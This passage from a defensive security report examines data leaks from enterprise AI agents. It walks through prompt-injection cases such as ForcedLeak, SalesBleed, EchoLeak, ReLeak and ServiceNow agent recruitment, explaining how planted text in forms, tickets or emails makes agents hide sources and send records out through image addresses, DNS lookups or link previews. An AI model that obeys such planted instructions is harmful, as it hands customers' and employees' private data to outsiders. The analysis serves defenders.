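- keep manual approval of tool calls switched on, despite the danger that users tire of it;
- consider CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans the agent's actions, if they run the whole system themselves.

Supabase also promised a production mode with tighter restrictions, access tokens with finer limits, and a server that would apply a customer's existing row policies.

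The advice about production data works for programmers, who can usually test their code on invented customer records. The support agent has to read a real invoice to explain it, so the company must instead limit the live data the agent can read and control where that data can go.

Some of Supabase's safeguards also depend on how customers set up the connection. Supabase now runs a hosted MCP server, which it did not have when it replied. The server's basic address gives access to every project in the customer's organisation and does not turn on read-only mode. Customers have to add one option to the address to restrict project access and another to turn on read-only mode, although the addresses that Supabase's dashboard generates include both.

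### Salaries from permitted totals

A company can go further and give an agent only totals, so that no individual record enters its context. Tiger Data's *Best practices for AI agents* recommends asking the database for one computed answer, since agents sometimes retrieve large sets of rows and expose more data than they need. This reduces over-exposure, but someone who compares totals can still infer individual values.

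Suppose that a personnel agent may report the total pay of any group of ten or more employees but never an individual's salary. A department has 12 members, and only one of them, Dana, works in Leeds. A colleague asks for the department's total pay, and the agent answers £642,000. The colleague then asks for the total without the Leeds office, and the agent answers £571,000. Both groups are large enough, so both queries are allowed. If $G$ is the department, $s_i$ is the salary of employee $i$ and $d$ is Dana, then

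$$s_d = \sum_{i \in G} s_i - \sum_{i \in G \setminus \{d\}} s_i = 642{,}000 - 571{,}000 = 71{,}000$$

Dana earns £71,000. Raising the minimum group size would not help much, because the totals for 500 people and for 499 of them also differ by one salary. The colleague might not need to exclude anyone. If Dana joined in April and nobody else's pay changed, asking for the same total in March and April would reveal her salary.

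Read-only mode does not help here, since neither query changes any data. Row-level security does not solve the problem either. It removes forbidden rows before the database calculates the total, so an account that is not allowed to see Dana's salary gets a total that omits it. To report a correct total, the agent's tool needs access to every salary, so the company must rely on a separate rule to limit which totals the tool reports.

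*SAFENLIDB* (2025), a study of privacy in systems that turn ordinary language into database queries, calls this "aggregation inference". It also describes two related methods. In one, a user obtains harmless facts and uses them to single out a person in a later query. In the other, the user repeats a query with a slightly different boundary, such as employees over 61 instead of over 60, and compares the results.

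### Tests of six data agents

Wang and colleagues tested whether agents would help users reconstruct protected data in this way. They studied four open-source agents and two commercial ones, Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery agent. They wrote five templates for each of 14 types of attack and adapted each template to five business databases, which gave 350 attacks. They ran all 350 on every agent except BigQuery's, where three types did not apply. They then repeated the set on DB-GPT, one of the open-source agents, with each of three other models, which brought the total to 3,075 tests.

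Two types of attack involved reconstructing data from several answers. In one, the user asked a series of permitted questions and combined the answers. In the other, the user set a general goal, and the agent planned the queries and combined the results. An attack counted as successful if it had any unauthorised effect, so the rates below may include attacks in which the user did not recover a complete record.

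| System | User asks each question | Agent plans the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Four open-source agents | 8–44% | 20–40% |
| BigQuery | 12% | 12% |
| Databricks | 0% | 4% |
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 40% |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 4% |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% |
| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 8% |

Each rate for a single system or model is based on 25 attempts, so one success is 4% and small differences mean little. A rate can also be low for reasons unrelated to security. DataInterpreter, one of the open-source agents, often failed to connect to the database at all, which protected the data without any defence.

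The model made a difference, since three of the four models rarely completed a reconstruction that they had to plan themselves. None of them refused every time when the user asked the questions one by one. Each question looks like ordinary analysis, so the model has to notice what the answers reveal together. Databricks did best, and its agent often cited the policy it was following when it blocked an attack. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping such policies in front of the model throughout a session. Another of their attacks, which used a long series of harmless requests to make agents neglect their rules, succeeded in 24% of attempts on BigQuery and never on Databricks.

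### Limiting what totals reveal

Wang and colleagues argue that an agent should track everything it has disclosed in a session, instead of judging each query alone. For the payroll agent, the tool could store which people each total covers and refuse a new total if its group differs from an earlier one by only a few people. This would block the colleague's second question. But two colleagues could ask one question each and compare answers, so the tool would have to keep its records across users, and it would then refuse some people who had asked only one innocent question. A limit on the number of queries has a similar weakness, because two queries were enough to reveal Dana's salary.

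Differential privacy, another defence they mention, adds random noise to each answer so that the result depends very little on any one person. In a standard version, the noise follows a bell-like curve called the Laplace distribution, with a scale of

$$b = \frac{s_{\max}}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $s_{\max}$ is the largest salary the system allows for, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives people more protection. If $s_{\max}$ is £150,000 and $\varepsilon$ is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,b$, or about £212,000. The difference between the colleague's two answers would be mostly noise and would reveal little about Dana.

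The same noise hardly matters in a company of 10,000 people, where it is 0.04% of the £535 million payroll. For Dana's department it is a third of the total, so a manager could no longer use the answer to plan a budget. Each answer also reveals a little more, because someone who repeats a question can average out the noise, so the company still has to limit how many answers it gives.

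## Leaks from customer-record systems when permissions are respected

An agent that assesses sales enquiries or sorts support tickets has to read individual records rather than totals, and outsiders often write those records. For example, Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature connects a form on a company's public website to its CRM system. Anyone can submit the form without an account, and each submission becomes a lead, which is a record of a possible customer. The text stays in the CRM system until an employee asks the agent about it. The agent then reads the outsider's text while using the employee's permissions.

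Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, demonstrated an attack on Einstein, an AI assistant from Salesforce. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes how an attacker could plant harmless-looking support cases and wait for a sales representative to ask about the latest ones. Einstein could update contact details, so the planted text could make it reroute customer contacts through the attacker's domain. Read-only access would have prevented that, but later attacks on Salesforce's agents did not need to change any records.

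### ForcedLeak

On 28 July 2025, the security company Noma reported a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak and published it that September. According to The Hacker News (2025), it had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on.

According to Willison, the attack in *ForcedLeak* began with a lead form containing instructions for the agent to look up the email addresses of the company's leads and end its answer with an image whose web address contained them. The agent followed these instructions when a Salesforce user asked it about that lead. The user's browser then requested the image, which sent the email addresses to the image's server.

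Salesforce already had a defence against this: a content security policy, which lists the domains from which the browser may load images and other material for a web page. But one domain on the list had expired. Anyone who registered it could receive the stolen data, because the browser would still treat it as trusted.

Noma blamed weak checks on the agent's context, an overly permissive model and the gap in the browser policy, in a report quoted in Paganini (2025), *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce's fix dealt with the last of these, so an agent could still read a hostile lead and follow its instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that the company secured the expired domain again and enforced a list of trusted addresses for agents. The patch was in place by 8 September,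 according to Apostol (2025), *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*. A spokesperson told the news site Salesforce Ben that the patch stopped agents' output from going to untrusted addresses, and called prompt injection "a complex and evolving area".

### Lists of trusted addresses

Salesforce calls its list Trusted URLs. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that the software checks the agent's answer before the browser displays it. The software puts a marker in place of every web address that the company has not approved, which leaves no image for the browser to request and no link for the employee to click. The check also covers addresses hidden in a page's formatting and fake login screens that load material from an attacker's server.

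The check does not depend on the model recognising an attack, so it also works on an agent that has already followed hostile instructions. However, it applies only where that software handles the output. PromptArmor, which sells assessments of AI products, limits its analysis to Agentforce's chat inside the Salesforce web app and warns that the agent's tool calls need other defences.

A list of approved domains can also fail when every domain on it belongs to a reputable company. In January 2026, Willison described a flaw in Superhuman, an email product that allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms runs on the same domain and stores data sent in a web address, so an attacker could collect stolen text in a form on the trusted domain. Superhuman issued a fix. PromptArmor advises companies not to approve whole groups of sites that host other people's content, and to block images from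 approved domains unless the agent needs them.

PromptArmor also recommends data masking, in which Salesforce replaces sensitive values with placeholders before the text reaches the model. Hostile text then cannot make the model encode a masked card number, because the model never receives it. Salesforce can recognise ten kinds of data by their pattern, including names, email addresses and company names. Deal size is not one of them, so a company would have to mask that field by its sensitivity label. Another setting is meant to detect prompt injection, but it is still in trial, and PromptArmor says Salesforce appears to train AI on the data of customers who switch it on.

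### SalesBleed

Zenity reported new flaws in Agentforce to Salesforce on 1 June 2026 and published them on 24 September under the name SalesBleed. Zenity Labs, the company's research division, lists two reports in its *Security Research* index, one on data theft and one on phishing through the workplace chat program Slack.

The attack used the same public form as ForcedLeak. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) describes how an employee asked Agentforce to process a new lead, and the agent treated text inside the lead as part of the task. The agent could then read other Salesforce records, but only those the employee had permission to see. In its demonstration, Zenity extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, according to Zenity, an attacker could have used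 the planted text to request anything the agent's record-query tool could reach, which typically includes accounts and contacts.

To get the data out, Zenity first had to get past the Trusted URLs check. The check mishandled certain domain endings and character sequences, so an unapproved image address could remain in the agent's answer. The theft then relied on the Domain Name System (DNS), which converts domain names into numerical addresses. Before a browser can load an image, it has to look up the domain in the image's address, and that query normally ends up at a server chosen by the domain's owner. If the domain name contains stolen text, the owner receives the text even if the image never loads.

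Agentforce could also show the employee a message that security policies had blocked the content, even though the request had already gone out. The employee would reasonably assume that the defence had worked.

Data could also leak through Slack. When someone posts a link, Slack fetches information from its address to build a preview. Antipov explains that a link containing CRM data would therefore make Slack send that data to the attacker's server as soon as the message appeared, even if nobody clicked it. A separate flaw let the agent reply in Slack discussions without requiring confirmation or clearly showing who had started the message. An outsider could use this flaw to send employees phishing messages from a source they trusted.

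The hostile lead stayed in the CRM system, so each new request about it gave the attack another chance. Poireault reports that Salesforce finished fixing the address check on 18 August. According to Antipov, Zenity had confirmed fixes for the whole chain by 21 September, and risky actions in Slack now require the user's confirmation by default.

Closing the first exit made theft harder, because Zenity had to find a flaw in the new check instead of taking over an expired domain. But the fix left the public form and the agent's access to records unchanged, so the next working exit exposed much the same data. Zenity traces the technique of leaking data through images to a June 2023 demonstration on Microsoft's Bing and notes that it was still relevant more than two years later. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, used the technique before Noma did on Salesforce.

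SalesBleed is a reason to remove all images from the support agent's replies, even though its reply tool accepts them only from the company's own server. A plain-text reply contains no image for the customer's mail program to look up, and few answers about an invoice need images.

### Copilot Studio and the Capsule findings

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets companies build their own agents and connect them to other firms' software. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes a Zenity demonstration in which one such agent had a tool for reading Salesforce records. Injected text made the agent email those records to an outsider. A list of trusted image addresses would not have stopped the leak, because the data left in an ordinary email. Microsoft's fix was mainly a classifier for hostile text.

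In April 2026, the security company Capsule published attacks on Microsoft's and Salesforce's platforms. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that an attacker could enter instructions in a form and have company data sent to a server the attacker controlled. The attack on Microsoft, which Capsule called ShareLeak, started from a SharePoint form. PipeLeak, the attack on Salesforce, again used a public lead form, seven months after the ForcedLeak fix.

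Microsoft and Salesforce both issued patches, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). Microsoft also gave ShareLeak a CVE number in the public catalogue of flaws. According to the news site Claw Times, Capsule considered this "highly unusual" for prompt injection in a platform for building agents. The US vulnerability database rated the attack as simple to carry out and requiring no privileges. Capsule said that Salesforce had issued neither a CVE number nor a public advisory for PipeLeak by the time of publication. Without either, customers are less likely to learn that their agents were exposed.

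A vendor's patch also cannot correct every choice a customer makes when building an agent. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (December 2025) demonstrated an agent that leaked credit-card details and booked a trip for $0. A booking agent has little reason to read full card numbers, and the company that connects it to the booking records can withhold them.

### ServiceNow's cooperating agents

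Aaron Costello of AppOmni, who also discovered BodySnatcher, found another way for outsiders' text to expose records in ServiceNow. If one of the platform's AI agents, sold under the name Now Assist, cannot finish a task, ServiceNow's software looks for a suitable agent on the same team and passes the work on. AppOmni found that the default settings allowed this, because agents published to the same chat channel automatically joined one team, other agents could find them, and both available language models supported the feature.

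Costello set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents on a channel that only an administrator could use. One read support tickets and sorted them into categories. The other could read, create and update records in many tables. Costello also created a low-privileged user who could file tickets but not open anyone else's. The attack ran as follows:

1. The low-privileged user filed a ticket with instructions in its description.
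2. The administrator asked the sorting agent to categorise the ticket.
3. The sorting agent followed the planted instructions and recruited the more powerful agent.
4. The agents copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket.
5. The low-privileged user opened that ticket, as its owner was entitled to do, and read the contents.

ServiceNow's access controls had correctly stopped the low-privileged user from opening the confidential ticket. The agents could open it because they ran with the permissions of the administrator who had started the conversation. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator role and to send information out by email.

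ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended. It updated its documentation and, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, emailed customers about the risk and credited Costello. The feature stayed on by default. Costello agreed that the cause was not a bug in the AI and told The Hacker News (2025) that this made the discovery alarming.

ServiceNow's position had some merit, because companies buy specialised agents to work together, and no agent had broken an access rule. A patch that stopped agents from sharing work would have removed the feature. But if, as AppOmni found, many customers did not know that their agents formed a team, they could hardly have weighed the risk of letting them share work. Costello argued that companies should have to switch the feature on themselves.

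AppOmni recommends putting agents with different jobs on separate teams and requiring a person to approve outgoing emails and changes to records. A ServiceNow setting, off by default, can undo the approval requirement by letting all of an agent's tools run without approval if any one of them does. AppOmni also recommends monitoring agents for actions that do not fit the original task, and sells a product for this.

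### Whether narrower scopes would have helped

| Case | Entry point | What the agent could read | Exit | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak, September 2025 | Public lead form | Leads, including email addresses | Image address on an expired, trusted domain | Domain secured; trusted-address list enforced |
| ServiceNow, November 2025 | Description of a support ticket | Records open to the administrator | The attacker's own ticket, or email | New documentation; default unchanged |
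| Capsule's findings, April 2026 | SharePoint form or public lead form | Company data connected to the agent | Server under the attacker's control | Patches from both vendors |
| SalesBleed, September 2026 | Public lead form | Leads, accounts and other records open to the employee | DNS lookup or Slack preview | Address check corrected; confirmation added in Slack |

If the agent in ForcedLeak could have opened only the lead that the employee had asked about, the attacker would have received little more than the text of their own form and any notes that staff had added. The same limit would have protected the other leads and the accounts in SalesBleed.

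But sales staff also ask agents to rank the week's leads or find duplicates, which require access to many records at once. If 40 leads arrive in a week and one is hostile, the agent can leak the other 39 while doing what the employee requested. Limiting the agent to one week's leads and no accounts would still reduce the loss considerably in a company that keeps years of customer data. The same limits are appropriate against the PipeLeak attack, since it also began with a lead form.

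In the ServiceNow case, separate teams would probably have stopped the leak Costello demonstrated. The sorting agent might still have read the confidential ticket, but without the second agent it had no obvious way to copy the contents into the attacker's ticket. AppOmni claims only that separation limits an attack to whatever the remaining agents on the team can do. The company could also have had the agent process each ticket with the permissions of the person who filed it. The agent could not then have read the confidential ticket, but an administrator often needs an agent to compare tickets from different people.

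Narrow access reduces an agent's usefulness most when its job is to compare customers or connect records, which is a common reason to buy an agent. For those jobs, a company has to limit the set of records the agent can read and tightly control the ways data can leave.

### Demonstrations and known thefts

Researchers carried out all of these attacks to show that they were possible. CSO Online presents Capsule's attacks as the work of security researchers. The OECD's entry on Capsule's findings describes the flaws as exploited in practice, but an AI system wrote that text.

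The known thefts from Salesforce customers, including the Drift theft, did not require the attacker to deceive a model. In June 2026, Klue, a market-intelligence company, noticed unauthorised activity in the systems that connect it to its customers' software. Millward (2026) reports in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* that an attacker had used Klue's OAuth connections to reach data in Salesforce and other sales platforms. The victims included the security companies Huntress and Tanium.

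On this evidence, a company that uses Salesforce should deal with old and overly broad tokens before leads containing planted text. Thefts through such leads may be harder to notice, however, because SalesBleed could produce a message saying that the content had been blocked. Companies can search for past attempts, since a planted lead stays in the CRM system until someone deletes it.

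## Leaks from document search

With document search, the software chooses what the agent reads, whereas an employee who asks Agentforce about a hostile lead chooses the record. The software picks passages that resemble the question from anywhere in the company's files and, in some products, from email and chat. The agent may therefore read a file the employee has never opened or a message from a stranger.

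### From files to the agent's context

Much of the work happens before anyone asks a question:

1. An indexing program reads each file and splits it into passages, usually a few paragraphs long.
2. A model converts each passage into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The program stores the embeddings in an index, together with the text.
3. When a user asks something, the search software converts the question into an embedding and compares it with the stored ones.
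4. The software adds the closest passages, perhaps ten of them, to the model's context along with the question.

A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity of two embeddings,

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}$$

where $q$ belongs to the question and $p$ to the passage. The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Nothing in the formula depends on who is asking, so another department's confidential plan ranks first if it is the best match.

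Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, measured how often this happens in a system shared by several tenants, meaning customers or departments whose data must stay separate. Adding a permission check cut the share of test queries that returned another tenant's data from 98–100% to zero, with negligible added delay. They work for Red Hat and were testing their own design, which assumes that every document is labeled with the correct owner. They also assume that the model may leak anything in its context, so the system must check permissions before passages reach the model.

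### Three places to apply permissions

A company can build a separate index for each group of readers, so that a search of one group's files cannot reach another's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the strongest isolation but notes that storage and complexity grow with the number of groups. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026) write in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* that a passage shared by $m$ groups is stored $m$ times. If 20 departments may read the staff handbook, the company keeps 20 copies and has to update all of them.

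The alternative is one index with a filter, either before or after the ranking. If $D$ is the set of all passages, $T_k$ selects the $k$ closest to the question and $A(u,p)$ means that user $u$ may read passage $p$, the two methods return

$$\text{before: } T_k(\{p \in D : A(u,p)\}) \qquad \text{after: } \{p \in T_k(D) : A(u,p)\}$$

Both methods return only permitted passages, but filtering after the search may leave very few. Suppose an employee may read 5% of the company's passages and the search selects ten. If permission is unrelated to relevance, the chance that all ten are forbidden is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, and the agent then receives no passages. People mostly ask about their own work, so the real loss is probably smaller. Arceo and Narsing also warn that filtering after the search finds less as the collection grows, and recommend databases that can apply the filter during the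 search.

Filtering after the search is also riskier, because the search has already fetched the forbidden text and a single bug can let it through. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) simulated such bugs in application code and found leaks in 0.2% of 1,000 queries, compared with none when the database filtered the rows itself. That rate depends on which bugs the simulation included, but at 10,000 queries a day it would mean 20 leaks.

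A 2026 study by Namboothiri found a much higher rate, with unauthorised material exposed in 86.1% of queries when the system searched first and filtered afterwards. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite this figure as a reason to check permissions early in *Protection Is Not One Event*, a survey of 118 studies of defences for document search. The figure may count passages that the search fetched rather than those that reached the model, because filtering after the search can work. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested several methods on agents' stored memories, which raise the same problem as files. An unrestricted search put forbidden items in 82% of 100,000 contexts. Filtering after the search was one of three comparison methods whose 180,000 contexts contained no forbidden items.

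In the same experiment, checking permissions before ranking also kept out every forbidden item. The agents found more of the material they were allowed to see than with an unrestricted search, because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results. They found just as much when the filter ran after ranking, but each test had only eight distracting items and the late filter could choose from 20 results. A large company's files would be a harder test for the late filter.

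Late filtering can also leak data even when it removes every forbidden result. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) shows that a legitimate database user can infer hidden data from how long a query takes or from details of the filtered response.

### When the permissions are wrong

An index usually holds copies of permissions, which go out of date. If each passage carries a list of readers, a policy change requires updating every affected passage. Suppose the index refreshes each night and an employee leaves the personnel department in the morning. The file system blocks the employee's access at once, but the agent can keep quoting personnel files to them until the index refreshes. Checking each result against the file's current permissions prevents this but requires extra requests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses both filters in its running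 example and keeps the most restricted files in a separate index.

Liu and colleagues describe work by Chakraborttii and colleagues showing that some indexes also keep the embeddings of deleted passages until someone rebuilds the index. An attacker with access to the index may be able to reconstruct part of the text from those embeddings.

The indexing program creates a different risk because it has to read everything, so it runs under an account with very wide access. Budigi and Sirigiri point out that databases built for embeddings have no access control of their own. If a developer connects the agent to the index through the indexing account and forgets to add a filter, every employee can retrieve every passage. The original file permissions are still correct, but the search does not check them.

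Some permissions are up to date but too broad. Suppose a manager once shared a pay-review spreadsheet with the whole company so that three colleagues could open it, and nobody else came across it for years. An employee who asks the agent how pay bands work may now receive several rows of it. The filter is working correctly, since the employee is allowed to open the file. Oso's figures on unused access suggest that such files are common. The company has to correct the sharing settings or leave the folder out of the index.

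Software that guesses permissions is a poor substitute for explicit permissions. Liu and colleagues report that an AI filter that inferred what each role should see had an F1 score of 0.89, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. Both missed and mistaken blocks lower F1. Another filter for confidential material caught only about 74% of what it should have when users did not name the project they were asking about.

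### What a correct filter leaves unchecked

A filter checks that the person asking is allowed to read a passage, but other people might also see the answer. If a finance director asks the agent a question in a group chat, the agent can use the director's permissions to find unpublished financial results and include them in a reply that the whole group reads. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that the search should return only passages that everyone involved is allowed to read. This would make the agent less useful to the director in a group chat than in a private one.

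Checking answers for copied text can still let facts leak, because the model can state them in other words. Liu and colleagues built a test collection of 192 documents, each containing three hidden facts, and added a guard that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document. The guard eliminated long verbatim copying, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the last reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from the model Qwen3-8B.

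A permission filter also does not check whether a passage is trustworthy. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attacker with few privileges can plant instructions in an ordinary document that everyone may read. In August 2024, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* gave an early demonstration involving Slack AI, an assistant that answers questions from a company's chat messages and uploaded files. It described how a workspace member could post instructions in a public channel and obtain data from private channels they could not open.

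The victim in the demonstration had a secret key in a private channel and asked Slack AI about it. The search retrieved the key and the attacker's public message, both of which the victim was allowed to read. The answer contained a link with the key in its address. Willison (2024) explains in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* that the attacker received the key only if the victim clicked the link. Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor's post, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*.

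### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that, unlike the Slack attack, required neither an insider nor a click. Ravia (2025) gives the researchers' own account in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. "Zero-click" means that the victim does not have to open a link or approve anything.

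Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. To answer an employee's question, it searches the employee's mailbox, OneDrive files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Outsiders cannot use Copilot, but they can send email to a mailbox it searches.

The attacker's email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot about a subject the email appeared to cover. To make that likely, the researchers wrote one long email with sections on many ordinary office subjects, such as leave and training new staff. A search that splits the email into passages can match it to many questions. The researchers did not know how Microsoft's search worked, but Copilot retrieved the email when they asked about various topics.

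The email was now in Copilot's context beside the employee's private material. It directed Copilot to choose the most sensitive information there and put it in the web address of an image. Microsoft had several defences in place, and the researchers got past each of them:

- **Injection classifier.** A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. The email never mentioned AI and read like instructions to its human recipient, so the classifier did not flag it.
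- **Link filter.** Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers. The filter missed a less common way of writing links, which also worked for images.
- **Approved domains.** The browser would load images only from domains on Microsoft's list. The list included Microsoft Teams, which had a service that fetched other web addresses on request. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams passed the address with the stolen data to the attacker's server.
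- **Source references.** Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, which could have alerted the employee. The email persuaded it to leave this one out.

The researchers had first found a similar route through SharePoint, but it required the employee to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams route did not require that step and could expose anything in Copilot's context, including earlier messages in the conversation and any files the search had retrieved.

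Copilot opened only what the employee could open. Ravia calls the flaw an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. A permission filter cannot detect this, because the employee is allowed to read both the outsider's email and the private file.

### How Microsoft fixed it

Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft fully fixed the flaw in May 2025, about four months after its discovery. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

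According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. It also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some situations. These options go further because they keep the hostile email away from the private files. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would fail by design if Copilot never used email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. Ravia believed that no setting available at the time could have prevented the attack.

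Keeping internal and outside sources apart makes some ordinary questions harder to answer. A salesperson who asks whether a client has accepted the latest terms needs an answer that draws on both the client's email and the internal draft of the contract. Reddy and Gujral suggest using internal sources by default and including outside ones only when the user asks for them. They worked from published information and did not reproduce the attack, so their assessment of which defences would have stopped it is theoretical.

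### GeminiJack and ReLeak

Google's equivalent product, Gemini Enterprise, had a similar weakness, which the security company Noma named GeminiJack. Noma discovered it in June 2025 and told Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reports that attackers could put the hostile text in a document, a calendar invitation or an email. The data again left in a request for an image, but SC Media describes the stolen material as the results of a search the attacker wanted. An attacker could therefore target a particular subject instead of relying on what the employee's question had brought up.

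Besides changing the route by which data could leave, Google separated its document search from the part of Gemini that handles instructions, according to *GeminiJack Shows Why Productive AI Must Be Secure*, a blog post that relies on public reporting. The separation was meant to make it harder for text in a retrieved document to steer the system.

Copilot remained vulnerable. In June 2026, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described an attack by the security company Varonis that began when an employee clicked a specially written link. The link directed Copilot to search the employee's data. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* explains that the results left through Bing's image search, which was allowed by the browser's list of approved domains. Microsoft fixed that flaw as well.

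On 3 December 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. The researchers had used AI agents to write and test hostile prompts. Each attack began with an outside email and needed no click, and Microsoft's injection classifier again failed to stop them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes three exits:

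| Exit | How the data left | Microsoft's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Image in the answer | Bing fetched an image address containing the data | 15 November 2026 |
| Generated file | Microsoft's background software opened an address inside a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file | 11 November 2026 |
| Code interpreter | Python code sent the data directly to an outside server | 17 September 2026 |

A ban on images would have blocked only the first leak. The second could continue after the conversation ended, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, because Microsoft's software processed the saved file later. The third worked even though Microsoft's documentation said that the code interpreter had no outgoing network access. An employer would also struggle to notice such leaks. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that in a similar attack on ChatGPT, the request came from the provider's servers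 and might leave no trace on the company's own devices.

Cato knew of no affected customers, but its researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The record supports this conclusion for the routes by which data can leave Copilot. Microsoft closed each route after it was reported, but Copilot had meanwhile gained new abilities, some of which could also send data out. An attacker could obtain any data the victim had permission to access, so a company can reduce the loss from undiscovered attacks by restricting access to over-shared files.

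### Poisoned documents

The emails in EchoLeak and ReLeak are poisoned documents, which are texts that someone plants in a searchable collection to manipulate the system's output. Some poisoned documents contain instructions, while others contain false statements, such as a fake refund policy, meant to produce a wrong answer.

Defenders can screen documents before indexing them, discount suspicious passages during the search, or compare answers based on different passages so that one bad document has less influence. Liu and colleagues cite a guardrail that caught every attack in its test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless inputs, but the attackers in that test did not adapt to the defence. A different detector missed up to about 96% of malicious documents when attackers knew how the search system worked and tailored the documents to it. Few outsiders know a company's search system that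 well, so 96% is closer to a worst case than to the rate a company should expect.

Even when a defence holds up in testing, the results may show little about whether it prevents leaks. Of the 118 studies in the survey, 47 mainly measured whether the system gave correct, unmanipulated answers or credited the right sources, and none of those 47 reported whether an attacker had recovered protected text. A system could score perfectly on such a test and still disclose confidential files.

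For the support agent, a company can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing what goes into the index. The help pages and pricing rules that the agent may search fit in a small separate index, built under an account that can read nothing else. Only a few named staff should be able to add files. If support staff can save customers' attachments in an indexed folder, a stranger can plant a document by attaching it to a complaint. With this restriction, the agent would lose access to useful fixes that customers send in, unless an employee checked them and rewrote them as help pages.

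## Why tools that are safe alone can leak together

Keeping strangers' documents out of the search index makes one tool safer, but the support agent also reads customers' words elsewhere. A company that reviews the agent's four tools one at a time can judge each correctly and still miss a leak, because each review covers only part of the route along which data leaks. That route runs from a private source to an exit. If an attacker uses injected text, it also includes the entry point where that text arrived.

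### Counting the routes

The support agent, as first set up, has two entry points: the customer's ticket and the notes field in the CRM system. Its three private sources are the CRM records, the billing database and the internal files. It has two exits, because data can leave in the text of a reply or in the address of an image. An attacker needs one of each, so the number of possible routes is

$$N = E \times S \times X = 2 \times 3 \times 2 = 12$$

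where $E$, $S$ and $X$ are the numbers of entry points, private sources and exits. The company therefore has four tools to review but twelve routes to consider. For over-exposure, which needs no entry point, only the six pairs of source and exit matter.

Suppose the company adds a web-fetch tool, which returns the text of a public web page, so that the agent can read pages that customers link to. The tool is an entry point because outsiders write web pages, and it is also an exit because the agent can put data in the address it requests. Adding it creates 15 more routes, for a total of $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$.

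The number of routes does not measure risk, since some routes are far more useful to an attacker than others. The text of a reply, for example, reaches only the customer on the ticket. Because the factors multiply, removing one source or exit can eliminate several routes. If the company removes images from replies and limits document search to public pages, the original four tools have two private sources and one exit, which leaves four routes.

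Security engineers have no general method for proving that tools that are safe alone are also safe together. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that are insecure even though each component is secure. It calls for proofs that components remain secure when a developer combines them, and lists this as an open problem.

### A route in which every call is allowed

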